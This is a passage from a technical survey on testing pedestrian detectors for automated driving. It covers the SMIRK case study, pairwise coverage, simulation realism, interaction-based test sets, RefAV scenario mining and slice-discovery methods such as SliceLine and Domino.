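The child accounts for 97% of the detector's misses. The internal test could not have revealed this, since it contained no child. The detector had not seen the other two figures either, yet it found them almost every time, so novelty alone does not explain the result. Within 80 meters the detector missed only 210 pedestrians of any kind, so at least 3,916 of the 4,126 missed children were farther away. Borg and colleagues attribute the distant misses to the few pixels that a distant child occupies, and count everything beyond 80 meters as outside the ODD. With a limit of 100 meters, the same misses would have counted against the system.

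Overall recall also depends on the design of the set. The child makes up a third of the verification data but only an eighth of all the figures. If it had made up an eighth of the verification data, the same detector's overall recall would have been about 0.992 instead of 0.979.

In this study, "occluded" refers to pedestrians whose box touches the edge of the image because they are entering or leaving the camera's view, not to people behind a parked car. The detector missed 165 pedestrians in this slice and also missed 165 within 50 meters. These are probably the same cases, which would mean that all of its misses within 50 meters were at the edge of the image.

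The anomaly detector, which the team had added to reduce false positives, cut those within 80 meters from 330 to 23, below the required limit. But it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 meters of the car, and 2,546 of these were of the construction worker. Recall fell from 0.999 to 0.962 for the male slice and barely changed for the female slice. Each slice consists of a single figure, so this is not evidence of a difference between men and women. The cause could be the worker's clothes or anything else that sets him apart from the figures in the training data.

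SMIRK's requirements allow the system to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 meters. With the anomaly detector, it missed 3.2% across all figures. Borg and colleagues also report a separate check for children, which they consider the most troublesome slice. The construction worker appeared within 50 meters in about 29,000 images, so the 2,546 rejected detections alone amount to a miss rate of almost 9% for this figure, which is above the 7% limit.

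The team tested the complete braking system along six dimensions: the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and crossing angle, and the car's speed. They used a pairwise testing tool to reduce the 2,430 possible combinations to 25 scenarios. The car began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 meters ahead. The car slowed from 11 to about 3 meters per second before one impact, but hardly at all before the other. The system also passed when the team randomly varied the numerical values by up to 10%, and it never braked for the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in 13 further scenarios.

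The 25 scenarios are too few to give the complete pairwise coverage that Borg and colleagues report. Six figures and five crossing angles make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list includes 21 of these pairs, and a child moving straight toward the car is one of those missing. A tester can catch an error like this by multiplying the sizes of the two largest dimensions. If no rule excludes any of their pairs, complete coverage needs at least that many tests.

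### When the description is incomplete

A test set can cover every dimension in the description and still miss one that nobody wrote down, such as the pixel-level properties that Willers and colleagues warn about. A coverage figure of 100% can make this problem worse, because readers may think it refers to all the conditions on the road rather than only the listed ones.

Checklists make omissions from a test set less likely. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* presents CV-HAZOP, a checklist of more than 1,000 things that can disturb a vision system, produced by a systematic risk analysis. Testers can compare a planned or existing dataset with the checklist to find which hazards it lacks. But such a checklist includes only hazards that experts could imagine.

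The method also requires few new tests when a dimension has been left out. Gladisch and colleagues had 420 tests for a 15-dimensional model of roads and lanes, then added road friction as a dimension with four values. If all the old tests had used normal friction, 63 new ones would restore full pairwise coverage. If friction had happened to vary at random in the old tests, the team would usually need no new tests and would only have to record the friction values. Someone must first notice the missing dimension, for instance after a failure on the road.

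After the specification is written, Willers and colleagues propose searching the raw data for kinds of images it missed. A neural network compresses each image into a small set of numbers, which is a point in a latent space, and the tester samples from that space. *CIT4DNN* (2024) applies combinatorial testing to the latent space of a model that generates images, so the dimensions come from the data instead of from experts. Such a dimension may have no name, so a tester who finds that a detector fails at one end of it may not be able to tell a driver what to record. The search is also limited to variation in the network's training images.

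These replies improve a written description but do not show that it is complete, so testers still need a random sample of driving to measure the effect of unlisted conditions.

### Whether simulated images are good enough

Many of the combinations on such a list are dangerous or hard to find, so testers simulate them. *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving* (Bernhard, 2024) adds that recordings from real traffic become repetitive as they accumulate. A simulator also supplies exact labels at no extra cost. However, a detector may respond differently to a rendered child than to a real one, in which case the test would not show how well it detects real children.

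In the SMIRK study, Borg and colleagues report that hardly anything varied in their simulated scenes apart from the clouds, and that nothing appeared unless a script had put it there. Their results are therefore much weaker evidence about false alarms than about missed pedestrians, because a real country road has mailboxes, signposts and animals, while the simulated one had a few geometric shapes. All pedestrians shared one radar signature and all shapes another, and they acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the system test results. They had found in earlier work that very similar scenarios can lead to considerably different results in different simulators.

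Simulations have become more varied. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, a synthetic dataset that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. They also describe generative world models, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, which learn from recordings how a scene looks and develops. However, a simulated image that looks realistic to a person may still differ from a camera image in ways that affect a detector.

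A direct comparison would provide better evidence. A team could record scenes on a test track, rebuild them in the simulator and run the same detector on both versions. If the miss rate rises by a similar amount from day to night in both, the simulator is probably informative about the effect of darkness, even if its absolute miss rates are wrong. The team would have to repeat this for fog, rain and every other condition it wants to simulate. Borg and colleagues call for comparisons with physical tests in controlled environments. Until such results are available, it is safer to use simulation to find combinations of conditions that look dangerous and then record real examples of them. Drivers can use the abstract test cases of Gladisch and colleagues as instructions for these recordings.

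Every pedestrian in SMIRK's scenarios also moves in a straight line at constant speed, whatever the car does. Real pedestrians hesitate, speed up or step back when they see a car coming. More realistic images would not remove this limitation, and a list of conditions such as light, weather and clothing does not describe these reactions.

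## Test sets built from interactions with pedestrians

Testers who want to include realistic reactions can choose recordings by how the car and a pedestrian interact, so that each test case is one interaction. For example, a pedestrian might cross in front of the car, start to cross and turn back, or wait at the curb while the driver slows down.

Most pedestrians in a recording never affect the car. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (Herman, Wagner et al., 2020) describes 74 hours of city driving that Bosch recorded in southern Germany. Software extracted the tracks (paths) of 93,162 pedestrians. Only 7% of the tracks crossed the road, and about 40% of these belonged to actors whom the team had placed along the route. Without the roughly 5,500 actor tracks, about 4.5% crossed. A detector that missed all of these crossing pedestrians and no others would still find more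 than 95% of the people in the recordings. Herman and colleagues also mention an extension of nuScenes that adds behavior labels for only 6% of its pedestrians, because the others did not matter for the driving task.

Interactions also seem to be harder for software than other traffic. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of models that predict where a pedestrian will be in the next 1.5 seconds. The best model had a mean squared error of 581 squared pixels for pedestrians who interacted with the car and 227 for the others. Part of the gap may arise because interacting pedestrians are probably closer to the camera, where an error of one meter covers more pixels. *InterHub* (2024), a collection of interactions from several driving datasets, likewise reports that motion predictors and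 planners do worse on dense interactions than on ordinary driving data. Neither result shows that detectors also do worse on interactions.

### From a recording to a test case

The tester first needs a rule for what counts as an interaction. Many rules use the time to collision, which is the car's distance from the pedestrian divided by its speed. Herman and colleagues combined it with a corridor 3 meters wide along the car's path. They found 2,238 cases in which a pedestrian crossed in front of the approaching car, and for each they calculated the smallest time to collision while the pedestrian was in the corridor. The median was 2.84 seconds, and a quarter of the values were below 2.09 seconds. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) selects pairs of road users from nuScenes that do not share a path at first but later converge on one. To find pedestrians who emerge from behind an obstacle, a rule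 must also check the line of sight, for example whether a parked van blocks the camera's view of the person until shortly before the crossing.

Selecting encounters by how close the vehicle and pedestrian came in the recording would exclude many important ones. In one of the Bosch recordings, the driver began to brake about a second before a pedestrian entered the corridor, and the time to collision stayed above about 2 seconds. At constant speed, it would have fallen to 0.5 seconds. The recording looks harmless because the driver noticed the pedestrian in time, which a perception model would also have to do. The tester should therefore calculate how close the two would have come if the driver had not reacted.

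A program then applies the rule to every pair of tracks and lists the candidates. Crowded scenes complicate this step because one pedestrian may interact with several cars. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) keeps only cases with one pedestrian and one vehicle, and its last filters reduced 77 pairs to 34. This filtering suits a study of behavior, but a perception test needs the crowds and passing cars it removes, because they often hide pedestrians.

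The test case for each candidate can start when the time to collision falls below 5 seconds, the limit that Herman and colleagues use for relevance, or when the pedestrian first becomes visible, if that is later. It ends when the pedestrian has left the corridor or the car has passed. The start must not depend on when a detector first found the pedestrian, because a late detection would then look like a prompt one.

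Near-duplicates are common in recordings made for testing. The Bosch team drove three circular routes of 2 to 4 kilometers. At an average of 15 km/h, 74 hours would be about 280 to 550 laps, past the same crossings and often the same actors. A tester can keep one interaction for each combination of person, place and type of movement. People who cross together should count as one interaction, because a van that hides one of them probably hides the others too. Only about 1,800 of the roughly 5,000 pedestrians in IDD-PeD walk alone.

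The tester can then balance the types of interaction, so that routine crossings do not outnumber cases where people step out from behind parked cars. The Bosch team randomly selected 9,438 tracks for detailed labeling, balancing both crossing and non-crossing pedestrians and the kinds of location. If there are many types and conditions, pairwise selection can keep the number of combinations manageable.

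Annotators draw a box around the pedestrian in every frame and record when they first become visible and how much of their body is hidden. Each interaction used for testing has to be kept out of the training data in full, so that the two sets do not share near-identical frames of one crossing. With staged recordings, it is safer to hold out all of an actor's interactions, and some entire locations as well.

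### Early and continuous detection

Frame recall is the share of labeled frames in which the model detects the pedestrian. A tester who scores by interaction instead checks whether the model detected the pedestrian early enough and then kept detecting them without a long gap. What counts as early enough depends on the speed of the car. With speed *v*, reaction time $t_r$ and braking deceleration *a*, the car needs a distance of $v\,t_r + v^2/(2a)$ to stop. Dividing this by *v* gives the smallest time to collision at which a first detection still allows the car to stop:

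$$t_{\min} = t_r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

A vehicle traveling at 10 meters per second (36 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², needs 13.3 meters to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.33 seconds at its initial speed.

A hypothetical test set has 400 labeled frames from ten interactions, filmed at 10 frames per second. In nine of them, which supply 380 frames, a pedestrian walks or waits in plain view. In the tenth, a child runs out from behind a van when the car is 20 meters away. At constant speed, the car would reach the child after 20 frames. Model A misses the child in the first ten of these frames and misses ten isolated frames in the other interactions. Model B misses 40 frames spread over all ten interactions, but never two in a row. A gap in detection of up to half a second is acceptable in this test.

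| | Frames with a detection | Frame recall | Interactions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 380 of 400 | 95% | 9 of 10 |
| Model B | 360 of 400 | 90% | 10 of 10 |

Model A has the higher frame recall, but it doesn't detect the child until the car is 10 meters away. The car travels 5 meters before it starts to brake, and is still moving at about 23 km/h when it reaches the child. Model B detects the child in the first or second frame, and the car stops in time.

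The result depends on the assumed braking performance and reaction time, so the tester has to publish both. Some pedestrians become visible too late for any model to pass. If the child had appeared at 12 meters, for example, the tester should report the delay between first visibility and first detection instead of a pass or failure. Scoring by interaction also reduces the 400 frames to ten passes or failures, so a difference of one could easily be due to chance.

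Herman and colleagues illustrate the same problem in predicting where pedestrians will go, using a constructed scene in which a pedestrian near a zebra crossing may either stay on the sidewalk or cross. One model makes its error on the sidewalk and the other on the crossing. The usual measures do not distinguish them, since both models have an average position error of 3.059 and the same likelihood score. Herman and colleagues propose scoring only whether a model correctly predicts that the pedestrian will be in a zone ahead of the car. On this measure, the model with the sidewalk error scores 0.298, the same as a perfect prediction, and the model with the crossing error scores 0.207.

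They also fix the false alarm rate before comparing models, at 2.5% for predictions one second ahead and 15% for four seconds ahead. The one-second limit is lower because an unnecessary reaction at short notice is harsher and potentially dangerous. A test set of interactions with real pedestrians includes no such limit. A detector that reported people everywhere would pass every interaction, so the tester must also measure false alarms, preferably on ordinary driving.

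### Deciding which road users count

*Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022) uses reachability analysis to decide which road users could collide with the car. Reachability analysis is a method from control theory for working out which situations can lead to a given outcome. The simplest alternative is to draw a circle around the car with the stopping distance as the radius, but this ignores other road users' direction and speed.

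They describe a pair of vehicles by five numbers: the relative position in two directions, the relative heading and the two speeds. These numbers form a state $z_0$. The safety zone is the set

$$S = \{\, z_0 \mid \text{some controls } u_E \text{ and } u_C \text{ lead from } z_0 \text{ to a collision within time } T \,\}$$

where $u_E$ is the steering and acceleration of the automated car and $u_C$ that of the other vehicle. The calculation starts from all the states in which the two vehicles overlap. It then goes backward in time and adds every state from which some combination of controls leads into the set. In the example that Topan and colleagues work out, the car has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 3.5 m/s² until it stops, while both vehicles may steer toward each other. The full calculation took 228 seconds, and afterward a program could look up each object in 4.5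 milliseconds.

The zone is designed to contain every state from which a collision is possible under the assumptions. It also contains some states that pose no real danger, because the calculation leaves out walls, curbs and other traffic.

Topan and colleagues applied the method to false detections of nonexistent vehicles, which might make the car brake hard for no reason. A detector produced 4,644 of these on nuScenes. Only 35 (0.75%) were in the safety zone, compared with 305 (6.6%) in a circle based on the stopping distance. (One table in the paper implies 327 for the circle, but only 305 fits the total.) The circle still left out 13 of the 35 because it allows for the car's stopping distance but not for the distance the other vehicle could cover.

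They left pedestrians and missed detections to future work. Pedestrians are harder in one respect, because they can change direction almost at once. The car in the example with the child takes about 2.2 seconds to stop, and a person running at 3 meters per second covers about 6.5 meters in that time. A complete zone would therefore include everyone within about 6.5 meters of the car's path over the stopping distance, which on a city street includes most of the people on the nearer sidewalk. A tester who wants a smaller set has to make assumptions about what pedestrians are likely to do, and then loses the guarantee.

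### Recorded, staged and generated encounters

The Bosch recordings combine ordinary traffic with staged encounters. Instead of giving the actors a fixed script, the team told them to vary their routes and behavior realistically and to respond to the traffic. The actors made up about 6% of the tracks but about 40% of the crossings, so staging is an efficient way to collect interactions. Seven people took turns driving to reduce the influence of any one driving style. The team made the dataset to predict behavior, which limits its use for testing detectors. All the traffic is German, and the team left pedestrians at traffic lights out of its analysis. The tracks also come from an object detector whose detections the software matched with lidar points, so the count of 93,162 excludes anyone the detector never found.

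Fixed cameras avoid the narrow view from a moving car. For *Observation-Based Pedestrian Scenario Extraction for Virtual Testing*, Schachner, Kirillova and colleagues mounted a camera with two lenses about 5 meters above a junction on a university campus in Graz, Austria. Their software detects and tracks road users in each view and projects the point where their feet touch the ground onto a map. It then matches people who appear in both views, smooths the resulting paths to estimate speed, and converts the paths into a file that a driving simulator can run.

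A camera at this height can see a pedestrian behind a parked car before an approaching driver can. But its images differ from what the car's own camera would record, so on their own they can provide realistic movements for a simulation but not test images. A test car with its own camera and lidar would provide those images, and Schachner and colleagues drove one through the junction to check their measurements. The site is also very low-risk, with a speed limit of 20 km/h and no injury accidents in recent years. Children were so rare that the team had to search for them by hand.

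IDD-PeD covers much less orderly traffic. Bokkasam and colleagues selected it from more than 100 hours of driving in a dense South Asian city, by day and night, often on streets without signals or marked crossings. Pedestrians there may pause or turn back halfway across, and cars rarely yield. Annotators drew 494,854 boxes around pedestrians by hand, so the dataset does not depend on what a detector found. For each track, they also recorded whether the pedestrian interacted with the car and how, so researchers can score a detector separately on interacting pedestrians. The annotators covered only pedestrians who required the car's attention, which again leaves out anyone they overlooked or thought irrelevant.

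Near-collisions are rare in all such recordings, so other groups generate them. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) began with 336 critical encounters that drones had filmed at real intersections. They trained simulated drivers and pedestrians to imitate how the people in these encounters avoided each other. These agents then continued to learn in the CARLA driving simulator, where they took control whenever the time to collision fell below 5 seconds. This produced 198,157 episodes in which the pedestrians react to the car, unlike in SMIRK's scenarios. Human judges could not distinguish the generated evasive movements from real ones.

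The episodes are less varied than their number suggests. They all take place at two simulated locations with four crossing directions each, and the behavior is based on the 336 real encounters, about one for every 590 episodes. The images would also be simulated, so a detector's results on them would need to be checked against real scenes, as with any other simulation.

### Searching driving logs with RefAV

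A company with a fleet of test cars may already have thousands of interactions with pedestrians in its recordings, or logs, and only need to find them. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) turned this search into a public benchmark. It contains 10,000 descriptions of traffic situations and 1,000 logs of 15 to 20 seconds from Argoverse 2, a driving dataset with hand-labeled tracks. For each description, a search method must decide whether the situation occurs in a log and, if so, when and which road users take part.

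The benchmark uses 28 small functions that each check or combine simple facts about tracks. One finds road users who are turning, another those within a meter of a marked pedestrian crossing, and a third vehicles that a pedestrian crosses in front of. Others join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". To find people who cross in front of a car away from a marked crossing, a program takes all the pedestrian tracks, keeps those on the road, removes those near a marked crossing and keeps the ones that pass in front of a moving vehicle. By default, the function for the last step covers only the first 10 meters ahead of the vehicle, which a car at 36 km/h travels in one second. Someone testing a perception model would need to extend this range, since the model should detect the pedestrian well before the vehicle is that close.

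Davidson and colleagues produced 9,880 of the descriptions with a language model, which combined functions into programs and described each program in words. They ran the programs on the true tracks, checked the results and kept a varied selection. The model often reversed a relationship, so that "bicycles in front of the car" became a car in front of bicycles. The other 120 descriptions came from people who watched the videos, because combinations of the functions cannot capture many interesting interactions. In 2,090 cases, the described situation does not occur in the log. These cases test whether a method can return nothing.

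The main search method, RefProg, reverses this process. It gives the description and the list of functions to a language model, which writes a program that then runs on tracks from an ordinary detector and tracker. Its score is HOTA-Temporal, a version of a standard tracking measure:

$$\text{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\text{DetA}_\alpha \cdot \text{AssA}_\alpha}$$

Detection accuracy (DetA) is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct, missed and false ones. Association accuracy (AssA) measures how consistently a method keeps the same identity for each road user. The threshold α sets how closely predicted and labelled positions must agree, and the final score is the average over 19 thresholds. In the temporal version, a detection is correct only while the described situation is taking place. A detection accuracy of 40% and an association accuracy of 62.5% give a score of 50,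 their geometric mean, so a score of 50 does not mean that a method found half of the interactions.

| Search method | With true tracks | With predicted tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every road user of the right class | 21.4 | 19.2 |
| Match images to the description with CLIP | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| Program from a language model (RefProg) | 64.8 | 50.1 |

CLIP measures how well an image matches a text. With predicted tracks, it did worse than a method that uses only the type of road user from the description. CLIP received a separate cropped image of each road user at each moment, so it could not detect who was moving in front of whom. The programs did much better because they work with positions over time.

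Perfect tracks would raise RefProg's score by almost 15 points but still leave it 35 points below the maximum, so on this benchmark, errors in translating a description into a program seem to lower the score more than errors in tracking. No suitable function exists for some descriptions, such as those that involve rain or darkness. RefProg is also unreliable at the simpler task of deciding whether a situation occurs anywhere in a log. Its balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%, was 71.8% with predicted tracks and 81.1% with true ones, so a person has to check the results before they become a test set.

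The benchmark has since become an annual competition. The best entry in 2025 scored 53.4, and the top three in 2026 scored 38.50, 37.04 and 36.38. Scores from the two years are not comparable, because the 2026 leaderboard in Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026), *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*, lists RefProg at 26.27, about half its 2025 score. The 2026 winner scored 12 points higher than RefProg.

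Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, show where such gains come from. Their system, which finished third, initially scored 22.14 on the validation data. Repairing the tracks added 1.9 points. Better functions, including some that use a vision-language model to recognize hidden pedestrians, their actions and the state of traffic lights, added another 7.4. Running each program on real logs and having the language model correct it added 2.5 more. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model that writes the programs had changed the score by only 0.8 points.

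### Pedestrians whom the tracker missed

A search through tracks cannot find a pedestrian who has no track. If the detector under test also produced the tracks, the test set leaves out the detector's worst failures, the pedestrians it never detected. *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) describes this dependence on detection and tracking as a basic limitation of RefAV's method.

A different detector reduces the problem only if it makes different mistakes. The miss rate on a test set that a tracker has selected is

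$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{tracked}) = \frac{P(\text{miss}) - P(\text{miss and untracked})}{P(\text{tracked})}$$

Suppose the model under test misses 5% of interacting pedestrians and the tracker misses 4%. If these errors were independent, the measured miss rate would still be 5%. But both systems probably have trouble with the same dark or half-hidden figures. If the model misses four fifths of the pedestrians that the tracker missed, which is 3.2% of all interacting pedestrians, its measured miss rate on the 96% that the tracker found is (5 − 3.2)/96, or about 1.9%, which is less than half the true rate.

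Late detections can disappear in the same way. If the test case of the child and the van were built from Model A's tracks, the track would begin at a distance of 10 meters. The test set would omit the ten frames before that, and Model A's recall for this interaction would be 100%.

These gaps are sizable. The tracker in Graz missed 454 of 3,634 labeled pedestrian boxes, or 12.5%, although Schachner and colleagues had trained it on images from that junction. RefAV leaves out everything beyond 50 meters because current models struggle at longer range. Fifty meters is ample for city traffic, but a car at 100 km/h covers it in 1.8 seconds.

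Offline labeling, which uses the whole recording after the drive, can recover the missing beginnings of tracks. Software that has found the child at 10 meters can follow the track backward to the first frame in which the child is visible. Cao and colleagues do this and also reconnect broken tracks. These steps and a check for false detections raised their score for complete tracks from 31.05 to 35.96. The method needs at least one detection, so it cannot recover a person whom the tracker never found.

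Other sensors can supply that detection. A team that tests a camera model can select interactions with lidar, which does not need daylight, or with a fixed camera that has a view behind the parked cars. In staged encounters, a satellite receiver on the pedestrian gives the position without a detector. The car's own movements can also help find encounters. In the Bosch example, the driver braked before the pedestrian entered the corridor, so a search for braking would have found the encounter even without a track. It would miss encounters in which the driver did not need to brake or failed to notice the pedestrian.

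Searching the images directly is another option. Chen and Greer use CLIP to find the parts of a log that match the description, then run the program only on the tracks in those parts. In their tests, this raised RefProg's score from 40.17 to 48.30, and their full method reached 53.12. The method still returns only existing tracks, so a tester looking for missed pedestrians could stop after the image search and have a person review the clips.

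Human reviewers should also watch a random sample of the clips in which the search found nothing. Watching 300 clips of 15 seconds each takes 75 minutes. If none of them contains an interaction, then by the 3/*n* bound, the search overlooked interactions in less than about 1% of such clips. Even 1% may be a lot. If the search found interactions in 5% of all clips and overlooked them in 1% of the rest, nearly one in six clips with an interaction would be missing from the test set.

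## Slices found from the model's own errors

A tester who selects interactions, or conditions from a list, has to decide in advance what might be difficult for the model. Slice discovery starts from the model's mistakes instead. A program uses a labeled dataset and the model's predictions to search for coherent subsets on which the model performs badly. The tester can then collect new recordings that match these subsets.

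The main argument for this approach, as for random sampling, is that experts cannot list every weakness in advance. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) argues that it is extremely difficult to anticipate every age group, pose, background or lighting condition that might cause trouble. For instance, SMIRK's engineers made a separate check for children, but the anomaly detector mostly rejected the construction worker.

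Searching for groups of similar errors can reveal model failures that reviewing the worst errors one by one misses. d'Eon and colleagues examined a model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative. The reviews on which it was most confidently wrong were almost all mislabeled. When they searched for groups of similar errors, they found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had learned only from English text.

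### Searching combinations of attributes

If the dataset has metadata, a program can search it as a table. Each row is a pedestrian, and the columns record attributes such as lighting and distance, along with whether the model missed the person. Slice Finder, the tool from *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, compares the errors in each slice with those in the rest of the data. It reports a slice only if the difference is statistically significant and large relative to the variation in errors within the two groups.

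Slice Finder prefers slices with few conditions because people understand them more easily. Once "night" qualifies, it does not report "children at night", even if the error rate there is higher. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this rule can hide the most interesting slices. Their own tool, SliceLine, ranks all slices by one score:

$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar{e}_S}{\bar{e}_D} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{|D|}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

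The first bracket measures how far the slice's error rate exceeds the overall rate, and the second is a penalty that grows as the slice gets smaller. The user chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set the balance. The effect is visible in the earlier example of a detector that misses 5.8% of all pedestrians and 40% of those at night, with two hypothetical slices added:

| Slice | Share of pedestrians | Miss rate | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.99 |
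|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 5% | 40% | 4.65 | 5.65 |
| Children at night | 1% | 60% | 3.93 | 8.26 |
| Heavy fog | 0.1% | 100% | −34.52 | 6.09 |

SliceLine reports only slices with a positive score. At α = 0.95, the value Sagadeeva and Boehm use in most of their experiments, a slice needs more than 5% of all the model's errors to get a positive score, however high its own error rate. The heavy fog slice has only 1.7%, so SliceLine leaves it out even though the detector misses everyone there. With α at 0.5 or below, no slice can have a positive score. SliceLine also requires a minimum slice size, by default 1% of the data or 32 samples, whichever is larger, and this excludes the fog slice at any α. These settings suit failures that are fairly common in the test set. A tester interested in rare dangers has to change both settings or first collect more data on those dangers.

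The number of combinations grows too quickly to check them all, so SliceLine skips those that cannot be among the slices it returns. An extra condition can raise or lower a slice's error rate, but it can never add pedestrians or misses. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pedestrians, and the detector misses 200 of the 500 at night and 75 of the 800 children. "Children at night" can then contain at most 500 pedestrians and 75 misses. Its score would be highest with all 75 misses and only 100 pedestrians, the minimum size, which would give 6.38 at α = 0.95. If the user wants the ten worst slices and SliceLine has already found ten with higher scores, it can skip this combination and every narrower one without evaluating them on the data. It also skips any slice below the minimum size.

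This makes an exact search practical. SliceLine took less than 45 minutes on a computer cluster to search combinations of up to six attributes in a table of 192 million rows. The table had 75.6 million distinct attribute values, but only 209 were common enough to pass the size rule.

### Grouping similar failures

Few image datasets have such a table. The alternative is to compare the images through their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from them. Similar images usually get similar embeddings, so a group of related failures should form a cluster.

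Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, uses embeddings from the last hidden layer of the model under test. It gives the example with embedding $x_i$ the weight

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\,\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

where μ is the center of the spotlight and a larger τ makes it narrower. An example at the center has a weight of 1, and examples far away have a weight of 0. The program begins with a spotlight that covers the whole dataset, then moves and narrows it to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. (Loss is a measure of error that also takes the model's confidence into account.) The total weight must stay above a minimum, 2% of the dataset for images, so that the spotlight cannot shrink to a few bad cases. To find another group, the program reduces the loss of the examples it has already covered and repeats the search.

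On a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, the first five spotlights highlighted faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly covered faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The program found these groups without labels for age, race or pose, but it returned no descriptions, so a person had to look at the images in each group and work out what they had in common.

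*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also describes the slices it finds in words. It uses CLIP to embed images and text in the same space, then fits a statistical model that groups images with similar content, true labels and predictions. For each group, it averages the image embeddings, subtracts the average for the most common class and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For a group of cars, subtracting what all cars share might leave "snow" as the best phrase.

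Eyuboglu and colleagues tested DOMINO on 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. DOMINO found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, so an empty list from it is weak evidence that a model has no weak slices. The researchers warn that such tools can create a false sense of security, and that developers must still test on accurately labeled, representative data.

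The descriptions are also unreliable. *AttributionScanner* (2024) cautions that DOMINO's slices become less meaningful when the images differ greatly from the language-and-image model's training images. Such methods can also produce descriptions that a test driver could not use to record more data, such as "a photo of setup by banana", an example quoted in *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025).

### Correcting wrong attribute labels

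The Systematic Weakness Detector by Gannamaneni and colleagues combines parts of both approaches. It starts with a fixed list of attributes, taken from the kind of ontology that experts write for an ODD, and uses CLIP to create the missing table of attribute values. A program crops each pedestrian from the image, and CLIP matches the crop to the closest of several texts, for example to label the person as young or adult. SliceLine then searches the table for weak slices defined by one or two attributes. Each slice therefore has a description from the start, such as "adult, dark clothing".

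CLIP makes mistakes, however, and these usually make a weakness look smaller than it is. If some people labeled as wearing a hat have no hat, the error rate for the label is a mixture of the rates for people with and without hats. Let *p* be the share of objects labeled with the attribute that really have it, and *q* the share of those labeled without it that really lack it. The observed error rates are then

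$$e_{\text{with label}} = p\,e_{\text{with}} + (1-p)\,e_{\text{without}}$$

$$e_{\text{without label}} = (1-q)\,e_{\text{with}} + q\,e_{\text{without}}$$

where $e_{\text{with}}$ and $e_{\text{without}}$ are the true rates for objects with and without the attribute. These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

$$e_{\text{with}} = \frac{q\,e_{\text{with label}} - (1-p)\,e_{\text{without label}}}{p+q-1}$$

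Suppose 70% of the objects labeled with the attribute have it, 95% of those labeled without it lack it, and the observed error rates are 20% and 5%. The corrected error rate for objects with the attribute is (0.95 × 20% − 0.30 × 5%) / 0.65, or about 27%. For objects without the attribute, the same calculation gives 3.8%. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated *p* and *q* on driving data by checking 60 crops by hand for each attribute value.

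The equations assume that the detector's error rate does not depend on whether CLIP labeled the person correctly. This is doubtful because dark or blurred pedestrians are difficult for both systems. If 1,000 pedestrians in the example have the label and 9,000 do not, CLIP overlooked the attribute in 450 people. If the detector misses 60% of these 450, and CLIP's mistakes make no difference for pedestrians without the attribute, the same observed rates imply a true miss rate of about 40% instead of 27%. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive extra terms for this dependence, and their experiments indicate that it occurs. They leave the terms out of the search because estimating them would take too much manual work.

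The correction also magnifies small differences. It divides the gap between the two observed rates by *p* + *q* − 1, so the 15-point gap in the example becomes 23 points. If *p* + *q* is close to 1, the labels contain almost no information about the attribute and the result is meaningless, so the program discards the slice.

### What the detector found

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the method on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 portraits of celebrities with human labels for hats, beards and other attributes. The model under test had to recognize that each image showed a person, and was right 94.4% of the time. Its worst slices all involved hats, probably because it took the hat for the main object and answered "artifact". The human labels make it possible to compare the observed and corrected error rates with the true ones:

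| Slice | Observed with CLIP labels | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |

All four slices look much less serious than they are without the correction. The correction makes three of them look worse than they are, and women wearing hats drop from first place to third in the ranking. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable when a developer can investigate every slice, but one who can afford only one round of data collection would choose the wrong group. The correction did remove one misleading slice, which had ranked first and combined hats with pale skin, an attribute that CLIP could not label reliably.

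They then examined a pedestrian detector on BDD100K, a large driving dataset. They first removed small pedestrians, for three reasons. Neither CLIP nor a person can tell the age or clothing of someone who occupies a few pixels, small figures tend to be farther away and so may be less urgent, and size affects detection so strongly that it would have dominated the search. The results therefore don't cover distant pedestrians, whom a fast car needs to detect early.

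About 2,240 pedestrians remained, and the detector failed on about 6% of them. The worst slice was partly hidden people whose image was not blurry. It contained 14% of the pedestrians and had a corrected error rate of 22%. The next worst, at 21%, was people in dark clothing whose image was not blurry.

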